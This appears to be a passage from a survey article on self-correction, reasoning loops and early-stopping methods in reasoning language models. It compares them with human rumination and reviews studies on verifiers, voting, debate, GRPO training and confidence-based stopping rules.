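These explanations are plausible, but the researchers also had to adapt the tasks for models. For example, people drew the water level in the original cup task, while the models chose from four marked levels. A version of the apartment task that made a model rely on limited memory might have produced the result seen in people.

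To check whether psychology had helped them find harmful cases, Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of direct answers and written reasoning. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier comparisons, and none had as large an average loss as their own results. However, their results came from only six tasks, and models often react similarly to the same task, so the results are much less independent than 50 from randomly chosen experiments. The comparison suggests that psychology is a useful place to look for harmful cases, but six tasks are too few to establish how reliable it is.

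People and models can both do worse on a task because words are a poor way to represent it, even if they process words very differently. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the two think in the same way.

### A prediction that only partly held

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used the results on hidden rules to predict that written reasoning should reduce models' implicit bias, meaning their automatic associations between social groups and other ideas. People pick up many associations without noticing, from things that often occur together, and some psychologists think this also explains implicit bias. The prediction assumes that written reasoning disrupts this kind of learned association in models.

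The researchers gave models lists of words and had them assign each word to one of two groups. For example, a model had to put "Ben" or "Julia" next to words about careers and families. A score of 1 means that every choice followed the stereotype, and 0 means there was no bias either way. The averages across 15 stereotypes were:

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
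| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced bias in Claude and in the OpenAI comparison, which again used two different models, but not in Gemini or Llama.

Apsel and Jones then tested words that have nothing to do with social groups. People rate "cause" as neutral, for example, but associate it with bad things such as damage and illness because it often appears next to those words. If reasoning generally weakened learned associations, it should have weakened these too, but it did not produce a corresponding reduction.

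The theory from psychology correctly predicted that reasoning could reduce social bias, but probably for the wrong reason. More likely, some models have learned in training to avoid stereotypes, and reasoning gives them a chance to recognise one. A similar result in people and models is therefore not enough to establish a similar cause.

### People give up, models keep going

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared how long people and models keep working on a problem. Earlier research had found that problems people spend longer on also tend to produce longer reasoning traces from models. Wang instead asked whether longer attempts at the same problem were more successful than shorter ones.

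The main test used 400 visual puzzles that require working out a pattern and drawing the result on a grid. Among people, successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones at the same puzzle, while models' successful attempts had traces about 21% shorter than failed ones. These percentages are calculated from Wang's log-scale estimates of 0.241 and −0.234.

Part of the difference may come from people who gave up early. Among failed human attempts, the quickest quarter typically involved 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter 79, so some people evidently stopped after a brief try. When Wang accounted for the number of changes, the advantage of longer human attempts shrank by about half.

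On the visual puzzles, failed model traces also contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful ones of similar length. On a set of problems about relationships between things, they contained more repeated phrases, much like the traces that Marjanović and colleagues describe as rumination.

The results for other tasks were less clear. A test of everyday intuition showed the same pattern as the puzzles, although the result for people could have been due to chance. On the relationship problems, when Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both. A combined analysis found a difference between people and models, but each model had made only five to eight mistakes.

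Each model also attempted each puzzle only once, so the model results compare different models, not repeated attempts by the same one. Like other comparisons of natural trace lengths, they can't show that the extra reasoning caused the failures. But the puzzle results give a reason to doubt that models and people decide when to stop in the same way, even when both find the same problems difficult.

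### How far the comparison goes

Researchers have tested only some of the similarities between human rumination and machine loops. Liu and colleagues gave models tasks on which verbal thinking harms people, and found that written reasoning harmed the models on about half of them. Wang tested whether people and models persist in the same way and found that they do not. Most other comparisons are analogies, which can suggest experiments but are not evidence about how models work.

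The value of concrete thinking is one such analogy. A model may well do better checking a particular step than asking itself why its answer might be wrong. The licence-plate instruction offers some support for this, but it also told GPT-4o which feature to use, so it gave the model more than a concrete way of thinking. In Zhou's experiment, making a small model diagnose its errors more specifically lowered its score, because it kept choosing the same diagnosis. A specific thought may improve a person's mood even if it is inaccurate, but a specific diagnosis probably won't help a model correct an answer unless the diagnosis is accurate.

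New information matters for both people and models, but the evidence is much stronger for models. Many experiments have compared models' revisions with and without test results or other outside feedback. In the worry interview, each question is based on the person's last answer, so it adds no new facts. Yet worriers become more distressed as it goes on, and they rate the bad outcomes they describe as more likely than other people do. Similarly, GPT-4's scores for its own translations rose while the translations stayed the same. But the interview has no version in which people receive outside evidence, so it can't show whether this would help them.

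An instruction to keep looking for mistakes is similar to the stop rule "as many as you can", because neither says how much is enough. In people, the effect of such a rule depends on mood, but there is no evidence that models use anything like a mood to decide when to stop. One could test this by giving a model each instruction after a calm conversation and after one full of failure and frustration. Even if the results matched those for people, the model might only be imitating how frustrated people write.

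Another basic difference is that people ruminate about their own distress or problems, while DeepSeek-R1's loops were about fibre for a robe and seats at a table. Gemma's self-criticism after repeated failure looks more like human rumination, but it is unknown whether the model feels any distress.

The causes differ as well. Treynor and colleagues found that people who felt they had little control over their lives brooded more, and that stress was also linked to brooding. Small models can get stuck in loops because, for example, they imitate a stronger model's reasoning without learning which step comes next. Remedies for one are therefore unlikely to work directly for the other. In one experiment that Davey and Meeten describe, people who worried a lot had fewer intrusive negative thoughts after they practised paying attention to harmless words. Making a small model's choice of words more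 random may be enough to stop it from repeating a sentence.

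## What makes a loop useful: outside checks, independent attempts and training

A model that reviews its own answer often can't tell whether the answer is right. An outside check can show whether it is. If there isn't one, developers can collect several independent attempts or train the model to revise and reflect more carefully.

### Keeping right answers

Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 100 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining several facts. Its first answers were right on 49. When the researchers used an answer key to stop the loop at the first right answer, the number rose to 59. Without the key, GPT-4 had 49 right after one round of the loop and 43 after two.

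Users rarely have an answer key, but any check that reliably recognises right answers has the same effect. The software keeps whatever passes, so the corruption rate is zero and further attempts can raise accuracy but not lower it. Suppose a model starts at 60% accuracy and corrects 10% of its wrong answers in each round. If it also corrupts 3% of its right answers each round, it reaches 76% after 20 rounds and can never exceed 77%. If a check protects its right answers, it reaches 95% after 20 rounds. The 95% figure is optimistic, because the model will be unable to solve some problems however often it tries.

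Real checks also make mistakes. Suppose a program requests fresh attempts until one passes a check. Each attempt is right with probability p, and the check passes right answers with probability s and wrong ones with probability f. The chance that the accepted answer is right is then

ps/(ps + (1 − p)f)

If f is zero, every accepted answer is right, and a low s only means that more attempts are needed. But if the check passes even a few wrong answers, accepted answers are less reliable on harder problems. With a check that passes all right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the accepted answer is right 83% of the time on problems that the model solves one time in five. On problems that it solves one time in 50, this falls to 29%, because the model produces so many wrong answers that one often passes before it finds a right one.

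### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs in such detail that a program can check every step, so an error in the reasoning has almost no chance of passing. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof, about 17 million lines long, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude.

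A checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement in the file, so someone also has to check that the statement is the intended one. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certifies both the proof and the statement. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several proof checkers accepted the proof, including some written by third parties in other programming languages.

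The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the proof depends on.

These checks establish that the finished proof is correct, so nobody has to rely on Claude's own assessment of the 17 million lines. They are not direct evidence about the loop that produced the proof, because they don't show how often Claude tested drafts in Lean or how much the error messages helped.

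A proof checker also can't show what is new about a result. Claude had earlier produced a more limited result related to the hypothesis. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians studied how that result connected to previous work, while Claude and another employee wrote a Lean version.

### When the tests are wrong

Tests for ordinary software are less reliable. In *Reflexion*, some wrong programs passed the tests the model had written. Faulty tests also reject some correct programs, and the model then tries to fix code that already works.

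In *ExeCRE*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this second error on 182 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each problem comes with some public tests, and a model can help generate more, for example by writing a slow but simple reference program that tries every possibility. Software runs this program on small inputs and uses its outputs as the expected results. If the reference program has a bug, its tests may reject correct solutions.

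ExeCRE therefore has the model write ten reference programs, runs them all on about 300 inputs and estimates each program's reliability from how their outputs agree. If the highest estimate is at least 0.95, it uses that program to create tests. Otherwise, it uses only the public tests.

A majority vote among the reference programs can pick the wrong answer. In one example, a coupon is valid for orders of at least $25 with at least three items. Three programs apply this rule correctly, two require more than $25, and two require more than three items. For an order of exactly $25 with exactly three items, all four faulty programs reject the coupon and outvote the three correct ones. ExeCRE instead uses the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method that estimates each program's error rate from all the inputs together. On the other two inputs in the example, the correct programs are in the majority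 both times and each faulty pair is outvoted once, so the correct programs get much higher scores.

Dong and colleagues compared ExeCRE with two existing loops. In ConTested, a model writes tests and revises both the tests and the program. In TextGrad, a model criticises the program in words. The loops ran for 20 rounds:

| Method | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Llama 3.1 8B | Problems on which GPT-5.2's correct code drew criticism |
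|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program, no revision | 62.7% | 44.5% | 27.4% | 16.3% | – |
| ConTested | 55.6% | 43.6% | 16.2% | 7.7% | 105 |
| TextGrad | 69.9% | 52.6% | 31.5% | 19.4% | 113 |
| ExeCRE | 72.8% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 21.0% | 14 |

GPT-5.2's first program was right on about 114 problems, and the two older methods raised nearly that many false alarms. All four models did worse with ConTested than with no revision. This may be partly because the researchers had one model write both the code and the tests, while the original method used a stronger model or human help.

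TextGrad raised even more false alarms, yet it improved every model's score, so many correct programs must have stayed correct despite the criticism. ExeCRE removed most of the false alarms, but with GPT-5.2 its score was only 2.9 points higher than TextGrad's. False alarms evidently do less damage than you would expect from their number, although each one still causes an unnecessary revision.

About one in nine of the reference programs that ExeCRE accepted from GPT-5.2 was wrong, as were half of those it accepted from Llama. Because ExeCRE relies on disagreement between programs, it can't detect a bug that all ten share. Dong and colleagues tested how well it handles shared mistakes, but only on problems with at least one correct reference program.

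### Voting and debate

Many questions have no test that can check an answer. For these, the alternative to revising one answer is to take a majority vote among several independent attempts. A fair comparison gives both methods the same amount of computation.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared voting with debate, in which copies of a model read one another's answers and then answer again. They used three copies of GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 GSM8K problems. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

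| Responses per problem | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

Voting among independent answers does better than debate when both use the same number of responses. Debate looks slightly better when three debaters are compared with three voters, as in the paper that introduced debate, but the three debaters write six or nine responses in total. The second round of debate added nothing, while three more votes added 2.9 points. Debate also takes more compute per response, since each copy has to read the others' answers.

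Huang and colleagues see debate as another way to find the answer that several attempts agree on, with the models choosing it through discussion instead of by counting votes. Debate may have done worse than voting because a copy that makes a mistake can persuade the others to adopt it, while copies in a vote answer independently.

### Refining each attempt before the vote

A more recent study favours revision. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, had small open models write eight independent attempts at each problem. The model then took every attempt through four rounds in which it continued or rewrote the solution, criticised it and corrected it. Only then did the software take a majority vote. These are the average scores on five sets of mathematics problems:

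| Model | Vote among 8 attempts | Vote among 8 refined attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 24.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 22.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 44.6% |

The comparison gives both methods the same number of first attempts, but refinement uses far more computation. With refinement, the model writes 8 first attempts and another 96 texts (8 attempts × 4 rounds × 3 steps), so a fair comparison would be with a vote among roughly 100 attempts. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the methods at equal computation.

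They argue that further sampling would add little because models keep repeating the same approaches. On AIME 2024, two attempts contained about 1.2 distinct approaches on average, and 32 attempts only about 2.5. However, when the right answer is more common than any wrong one, more attempts make a vote more dependable, even if they add no new approaches.

Self-criticism also explains little of the largest gain. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4% with plain voting and 58.0% with refinement. When the researchers left out the criticism step, the model still scored 55.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from continuing and rewriting the solutions. Some first attempts may have been unfinished or in the wrong format, although the experiment didn't test this.

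More rounds did not reliably help either. On 40 AMC competition problems, Ministral with eight attempts scored 45% after two rounds and 40% after five, a difference of two problems.

Whether refinement or voting works better should depend on why the model gets a question wrong. Suppose 40% of attempts at a question are right and the other 60% all make the same mistake. A majority vote among nine attempts is then right only 27% of the time, and adding more attempts lowers that further. If one round of revision corrects 30% of the wrong attempts and corrupts 5% of the right ones, the share of right attempts rises to 56%, and a vote among nine revised attempts is right 64% of the time.

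On another question, 60% of attempts are right, so a vote among nine attempts is right 73% of the time. If revision corrects 10% of the wrong attempts and corrupts 30% of the right ones, the share of right attempts falls to 46%, and the vote is right only 40% of the time. The computation used for revision would be better used to add more attempts to the vote. Voting magnifies the effect of revision, whether revision raises or lowers the share of right attempts.

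With a reliable check, the right answer does not have to be the most common one. If only one attempt in 50 is right, a majority vote will almost certainly fail, but 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of including at least one right answer, which the check can pick out.

### Why training can encourage needless checking

Many reasoning models learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program scores each final answer. Training then makes every token in the better-scoring attempts more likely and every token in the worse-scoring ones less likely.

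The method can't distinguish the reasoning that found the answer from unnecessary checks afterwards. If a model solves a problem in 2,000 tokens and then uses another 3,000 to confirm the result, training reinforces all 5,000.

In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect while training a small Qwen3 model with GRPO. As the model's accuracy rose, words associated with checking became more common both before and after the point where a program could first find the right answer in the trace. The model also repeated its final answer more often in successful attempts than in failed attempts at the same problem. Rewarding success therefore also rewarded repetition, even though the repetition may not have contributed to the success.

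In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such a habit inside a model. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's output. When both processed the sentence "Wait, let me double-check to ensure I haven't misread the problem," the reasoning model gave more attention to "Wait" and "double-check" than Llama did. Ge and colleagues conclude that its training had made it oversensitive to words associated with reflection.

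This is weak evidence because the results shown cover only one sentence and two of the model's layers. Extra attention to "Wait" would also make sense in a model that has learned to check its work, and the experiment doesn't show that this attention causes excessive checking.

Their experiments with prompts suggest that the habit is easy to change. With no examples in the prompt, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote an average of 414 reflections (such as sentences starting with "Wait") per AIME problem and solved 10% of them. With five worked examples, it wrote fewer than three reflections per problem and solved 43%. But the researchers ran the models at temperature 0, which Pipis and colleagues found makes such models loop. Many of the 414 reflections may have repeated the same text, and the examples may have helped mainly by preventing loops.

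### Training the second attempt

An early way to train models to revise better was to reward them for the result of their second attempt. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, a method of this kind. On MATH problems, it raised the share of wrong answers that the model fixed from 9.5% to 14.5%, and changes from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. After training, a second attempt raised accuracy by 4.4 points.

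Most of the benefit of training came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The trained model still failed to fix about 85% of its wrong answers.

The study also shows why a model should practise on its own mistakes. Another method, which trained the model on ready-made pairs of wrong and corrected answers, worked nearly as well as SCoRe for repairing a fixed set of faulty programs. But when the model had to revise programs it had just written, it did worse than it had without the training. The mistakes in a prepared collection may differ from the model's own, and a collection of wrong answers gives the model no practice in leaving a right answer alone.

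### Rewarding parts of a trace

Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, applied a similar idea within a single reasoning trace. Their method, DASH, splits the trace into segments wherever the model states an answer, such as "the answer is 15", and rewards or penalises each segment according to the answer at its end.

Suppose the right answer is 15, and a trace states 12, then 15, then 15 again and finally 9. Ordinary GRPO would discourage the whole trace because its final answer is wrong. DASH fully rewards the segment that leads from 12 to 15, gives a smaller reward for confirming 15, and penalises the segment that leads from 15 to 9. It also scores the whole trace higher than one that never reached 15.

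Lee and colleagues tested this mainly on a model with 4 billion parameters and four sets of mathematics problems. Their strongest version built on DR-GRPO, a variant of GRPO designed to remove a bias related to length:

| Training | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 55.1% | 60.5% | 46.1% | 55.7% |
| DR-GRPO | 66.7% | 53.3% | 62.2% | 50.3% | 58.1% |
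| DR-GRPO with DASH | 67.6% | 57.4% | 65.3% | 47.5% | 59.5% |

DASH raised the average score by 1.3 points but lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2.8 points. According to the paper's conclusion, DASH had the best accuracy on AIME 2025, but in its results DR-GRPO without DASH scored highest. Adding DASH to ordinary GRPO raised the average by 0.5 points for this model and by 1.5 and 4.1 points for two others. Gains of a point or less could easily vary between training runs, but the average rose for all three models.

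The responses were almost exactly as long as with DR-GRPO alone. Phrases used to announce a change of approach became 41% less common, while phrases used to point out a contradiction became 13% more common. The researchers interpret this as a change from giving up on approaches to finding out what is wrong with them. The phrase counts fit this interpretation but don't measure whether a model was right to drop an approach.

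The extra credit for traces that found the right answer and then lost it seems especially important. When Lee and colleagues removed it from the GRPO-based version, average accuracy fell from 57.5% to 54.6%, which is lower than before any training.

### Cutting traces during training

Wei and colleagues' method, dynamic rollout editing, shortens traces instead. During training, it looks for the first sentence after which a program can extract the right answer. The model may still be partway through a calculation, so the method tests successive sentences until it finds one after which the model can finish properly with the same answer. It then removes the rest of the reasoning, has the model write a new final response and checks that the answer is still right.

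The method then adds the edited trace to the original's training group. A successful edit scores 1, an unedited trace with a right answer scores 0, and an unedited trace with a wrong answer scores −1. The model therefore learns to prefer finishing earlier. The method doesn't penalize the beginning that the original trace shares with the edited one, so training doesn't discourage the reasoning that found the answer.

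Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and tested them on mathematics, science and programming:

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 17,407 → 12,545 | 71.8% → 72.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13,609 → 10,572 | 63.6% → 63.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 14,572 → 10,979 | 80.8% → 79.8% |

Reasoning became 22% to 28% shorter, mostly through cuts after the right answer had appeared. Accuracy barely changed for the two smaller models and fell by one point for the largest. Editing may not have caused that loss, since ordinary GRPO on the same problems lowered the largest model's accuracy by 2.1 points. A general penalty on length shortened the reasoning by only 2% to 6%, and all three models were less accurate with it than with editing.

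The two methods have different effects because they target different kinds of overthinking. DASH penalises reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, so it mainly targets harmful overthinking. Editing mainly removes verbose overthinking, but it can also recover a right answer that a trace reached and later dropped.

Both methods need a correct answer for every training problem, and both could reward a lucky guess. If a model reaches the right answer before it has good reason to believe it, editing may teach it to stop too early. The small changes in accuracy suggest this was not a serious problem here. The habit of stopping earlier carried over only partly to other subjects. On programming problems, which were not part of the training, reasoning became 8% to 17% shorter, compared with 22% to 32% on AIME problems.

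## Rules for deciding when to stop

A developer who can't retrain a model can still decide how long it reasons or revises. This decision is easiest to analyse when the model has finished an answer and the developer must choose whether to keep it or ask for another revision.

### When another revision is worth making

The break-even point, c/(c + γ), also applies to a single answer. If the answer is right with probability p, another round helps on average only if p is below this point. With a correction rate c of 0.20 and a corruption rate γ of 0.03, as in the earlier example, the break-even point is 0.87, so another round is worthwhile for an answer with a 60% chance of being right but not for one with a 95% chance.

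A round also costs money and time. If k is the cost of a round divided by the value of a right answer, the round is worth making only if

p < (c − k)/(c + γ)

If a right answer is worth $1 and a round costs 2 cents, the threshold falls from 0.87 to 0.78. If a round costs 20 cents, it is never worth running, because even an answer that is certainly wrong has only a 20% chance of being corrected.

To use the rule, a developer has to estimate p, most obviously from the model's own confidence. Suppose a model is 95% confident in a group of answers, but only 70% of them are right. A developer who trusts the 95% will keep all of them, although revising them would raise accuracy by 3.9 points. A developer who knows how overconfident the model is can correct for it, unless the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, because then no threshold separates the two.

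One can calculate how good the separation has to be. If software revises only the answers that some signal flags, and the signal flags a share T of the wrong answers and a share F of the right ones, accuracy rises when

T/F > pγ/((1 − p)c)

Here p is the accuracy of the whole set. At 95% accuracy and with the same c and γ, the right-hand side is 2.85, so the signal has to flag wrong answers at about three times the rate it flags right ones. A signal that flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones would raise accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, while revising everything would lower it by 1.85. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes a similar minimum that depends on the task, so a confidence signal that is better than chance may still not be good enough.

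The rule also fails if c and γ differ between questions. In Reitich's experiment, a second model chose between two answers by Llama 3.2 to GSM8K problems. Over all the problems, c was 11.9% and γ was 1.6%, so the break-even point was 88%. On problems longer than five sentences, only 54% of the first answers were right, so the rule would recommend the extra step. But in this small group c was only 4% and γ was 7.5%, so the break-even point was 35% and the step lowered accuracy. The questions a model is least likely to get right may often also be the ones on which it is worst at recognising a better answer.

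### Signals that a trace can end

Early exit means ending a reasoning trace before the model would end it itself. The model may not have stated an answer by then, so software has to look for other signs that further reasoning won't help.

Caldarella and colleagues also tried stopping the model once its answer no longer changes. While the model is still writing its reasoning trace, the software repeatedly probes the trace for a trial answer, and it ends the reasoning once several trial answers in a row agree.

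Another sign is high confidence in a trial answer. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, 2026) introduced a method called DEER that uses this sign. When the model is about to change direction, for example with the word "Wait", DEER asks for a trial answer and averages the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. If the average is above a threshold, the reasoning ends. Otherwise DEER discards the trial answer and the model continues reasoning. Across 11 models and ten sets of questions, DEER shortened traces by 19.1% to 80.1% on average, and accuracy rose by 0.3% to 5.0%.

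*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models tend to be too confident in their trial answers, so DEER stops them only if they also produce the end-of-reasoning marker after the trial answer. On MATH-500, using the marker alone gave higher accuracy than using confidence alone. The models' learned tendency to end their reasoning evidently contained information about correctness that their confidence did not.

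Software can also measure uncertainty with entropy, which here means the spread of the model's probabilities over possible next tokens. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes a method that ends reasoning when the average entropy of the trial answers falls below a threshold. It also describes a probe, a small neural network trained to predict whether the model's current answer is right from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally).

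In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a model on 600 mathematics problems, recorded its activations at every paragraph break and fitted a linear formula that uses them to predict how many tokens of reasoning remain. On new problems, their software made words such as "Wait" less likely when the formula predicted that little reasoning remained. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output then used 16% to 39% fewer tokens on six sets of questions, and its accuracy did not fall on any of them. Tu and colleagues treat the remaining length as a measure of difficulty. But the reasoning they fitted the formula to also contains unnecessary checks, so the formula may predict a long remainder because the model habitually rechecks that kind of problem, not because the problem is hard.

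### Blocking "Wait" when the model is confident

Software can prevent needless reflection without ending the trace. In *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) do this by sometimes blocking the model from writing "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" or "Hmm".

At every paragraph break, their software generates a trial answer in a separate copy of the text and calculates a certainty score:

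C = 1 − (average entropy of the answer's tokens)/(highest possible entropy)

If the model's certainty, C, is above 0.9, the software blocks the reflection words with probability (C − 0.9)/0.1 until the next paragraph break. In one example, a model looking for the eighth term of a geometric sequence only had to simplify a fraction to finish. Its certainty was 0.926, which gives a 26% chance of blocking. Without the method, the model found the right answer, then wrote "Wait a second" and repeated its calculations. With the method, it simplified the fraction and stopped.

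These are the averages over three sets of mathematics problems and the science questions of GPQA:

| Model | Accuracy | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5% → 72.5% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.3% → 75.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% → 80.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 66.8% → 65.2% | 41.9% |
| Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1, 8B | 61.7% → 64.7% | 18.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.2% → 80.8% | 30.5% |

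The two models whose reasoning shrank the most were also the two that lost accuracy.

To test whether the certainty score matters, Huang, Lin and colleagues also blocked the words at fixed rates, using the 7-billion-parameter model and 40 competition problems. Blocking them a quarter of the time lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 81.7%, and always blocking them lowered it to 76.7%. With the certainty score, accuracy was 88.3% and responses were slightly shorter than at the 25% rate. Each problem was run only three times, so the advantage over the 25% rate is eight answers out of 120. Still, accuracy fell steadily as the fixed rate rose, which suggests that some of the reflection was useful.

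A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of being right. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a model split evenly between two one-token answers has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, when the maximum is 11.9. Its certainty score is 0.94, and the software would block reflection 42% of the time. Developers who adopt the method should choose the threshold through testing.

### Reasoning that no longer adds anything

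According to *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026), all of the signals based on trial answers show whether the model has an answer ready, but not whether it has finished exploring the problem. For example, a model working on a problem with two cases may give the same answer several times, with high confidence, before considering the second case.

The PUMA method first looks for reasoning that repeats itself. A small language model, trained to tell a new step from a restatement, compares each step with the one before. If the two are similar enough, PUMA prompts the reasoning model for a trial answer. It stops the reasoning only if the confidence in this answer is above 0.98 and the next repetitive step yields the same answer with about the same confidence. A separate rule for loops applies after 50 steps. If several steps in a row are repetitive, PUMA stops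 the reasoning as long as some earlier trial answer had a confidence of at least 0.8.

Across five models and five sets of questions, PUMA used 26.2% fewer tokens on average. Min and colleagues compared it with DEER, with a method called Answer Convergence, which stops when consecutive trial answers agree, and with Dynasor, which also requires the model to be certain. They counted the tokens spent on trial answers as part of each method's cost:

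| Method | Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1, 7B | Llama-Nemotron, 8B | Qwen3, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 58.0% | 64.3% | 81.7% |
| Answer Convergence | 35.1% (82% fewer tokens) | 21.9% (84% fewer) | 23.2% (91% fewer) |
| Dynasor | 45.9% (37% fewer) | 58.3% (5% more) | 79.7% (3% fewer) |
| DEER | 57.9% (22% fewer) | 61.2% (31% more) | 81.3% (22% fewer) |
| PUMA | 60.2% (36% fewer) | 64.7% (20% fewer) | 82.5% (28% fewer) |

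Answer Convergence ended the traces so early that Qwen3 solved none of the AIME problems. DEER kept most of the accuracy, but with Llama-Nemotron, generating its trial answers took more computation than stopping early saved. Compared with letting the model finish, DEER was also slower on both models the researchers timed, while PUMA was 1.28 and 1.40 times as fast.

PUMA's apparent gains in accuracy are less certain. The averages give all five sets of questions equal weight, though two are AIME exams with only 30 problems each. On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, PUMA lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.7 points for all three models in the table.

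The results also don't show that repetition can replace answer-based signals. Removing the repetition check from the 7-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 4.1 points and increased the number of trial answers the software needed to 3.3 times as many. Removing the confidence check instead lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. A trace can become repetitive because the model is stuck on a wrong answer, so the software still has to check the answer.

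### Deciding before or during reasoning

Early exit competes with two simpler strategies. A developer can decide beforehand whether a question needs reasoning at all, which researchers call routing, or can set a token limit. Guan and colleagues built a benchmark called OTBench to compare the three, using the traces that they had cut and probed at many points. For each strategy, they calculated the best possible result if an oracle made every decision:

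| Strategy | Highest accuracy | Token budget needed to match full traces |
|---|---|---|
| Routing: no reasoning or a full trace | about 73% | 71.4% |
| Token limit for each question | about 76% | 35.0% |
| Early exit for each trace | about 81% | 14.2% |

Full traces had an accuracy of 72%. An oracle with more options can't do worse, so the order of the three strategies follows from the options each one allows. A token limit can do everything that routing can, since a limit of zero means no reasoning and a very high limit means a full trace. Early exit can reproduce any token limit by stopping each trace where the limit would.

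Early exit offers the largest potential gain because attempts at the same question can be right at different lengths. For example, one attempt might be right at 1,000 tokens but wrong by 3,000, while another goes from wrong to right over the same span. A shared limit of either length gets one of the two right, but early exit can get both by stopping them at different points.

A real method has to guess what an oracle knows, and more options also give it more ways to guess wrong. Guan and colleagues tested one published method of each kind, and all three fell short of their oracle limits. For early exit they used ThinkBrake, which stops when the marker that ends reasoning is almost as probable as the most likely other token. They plot the shortfalls as curves and don't give a single summary number. No method could close the whole gap, because the oracle also benefits from trial answers that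 were right by luck.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, compared a learned rule for stopping early with a single token limit for all questions. They adjusted both so that, with high confidence, stopping early would turn a right answer into a wrong one on at most 5% of all questions. With Qwen3 models on mathematics problems without answer options, the learned rule saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more tokens than the limit, and its accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points lower than that of full reasoning traces. Its advantage was smaller on average on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. In 8 of 15 settings, which strategy saved more tokens depended on how much risk the researchers allowed, so the simple limit is sometimes the better choice.

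Routing relies on the least information, because it happens before the model starts on the problem. Sun and colleagues had models choose their own effort setting after reading a task, and the models' choices were not consistently better than random ones.

### Starting at low effort

Sun and colleagues had more success with a method they call naïve laddering. The model first tries a task at its lowest effort setting with reasoning switched on. If the result fails a check, the model tries again at the highest setting, and the user pays for both attempts.

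For every model and set of tasks, laddering solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting. The median saving was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected software tasks. Results for the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench were more varied:

| Model | Highest setting | Laddering | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 83.0% | 88.6% | −17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1% | 83.0% | −8.7% |
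| Kimi K3 | 73.0% | 84.3% | −30.5% |

Four of the eight models cost more with laddering on these tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 88% more. When the user's waiting time was included, valued at the average US hourly wage of $33.54, that increase fell to 54% and GPT-5.6-terra's saving rose from 4.8% to 19.5%.

The lower costs are more informative than the higher success rates. Laddering used the benchmark's own grading as its check, which gave it the same advantage as the early self-correction experiments with an answer key, so it could hardly do worse than the second attempt alone. Two attempts at the highest setting with the same check would probably also have solved more tasks than one.

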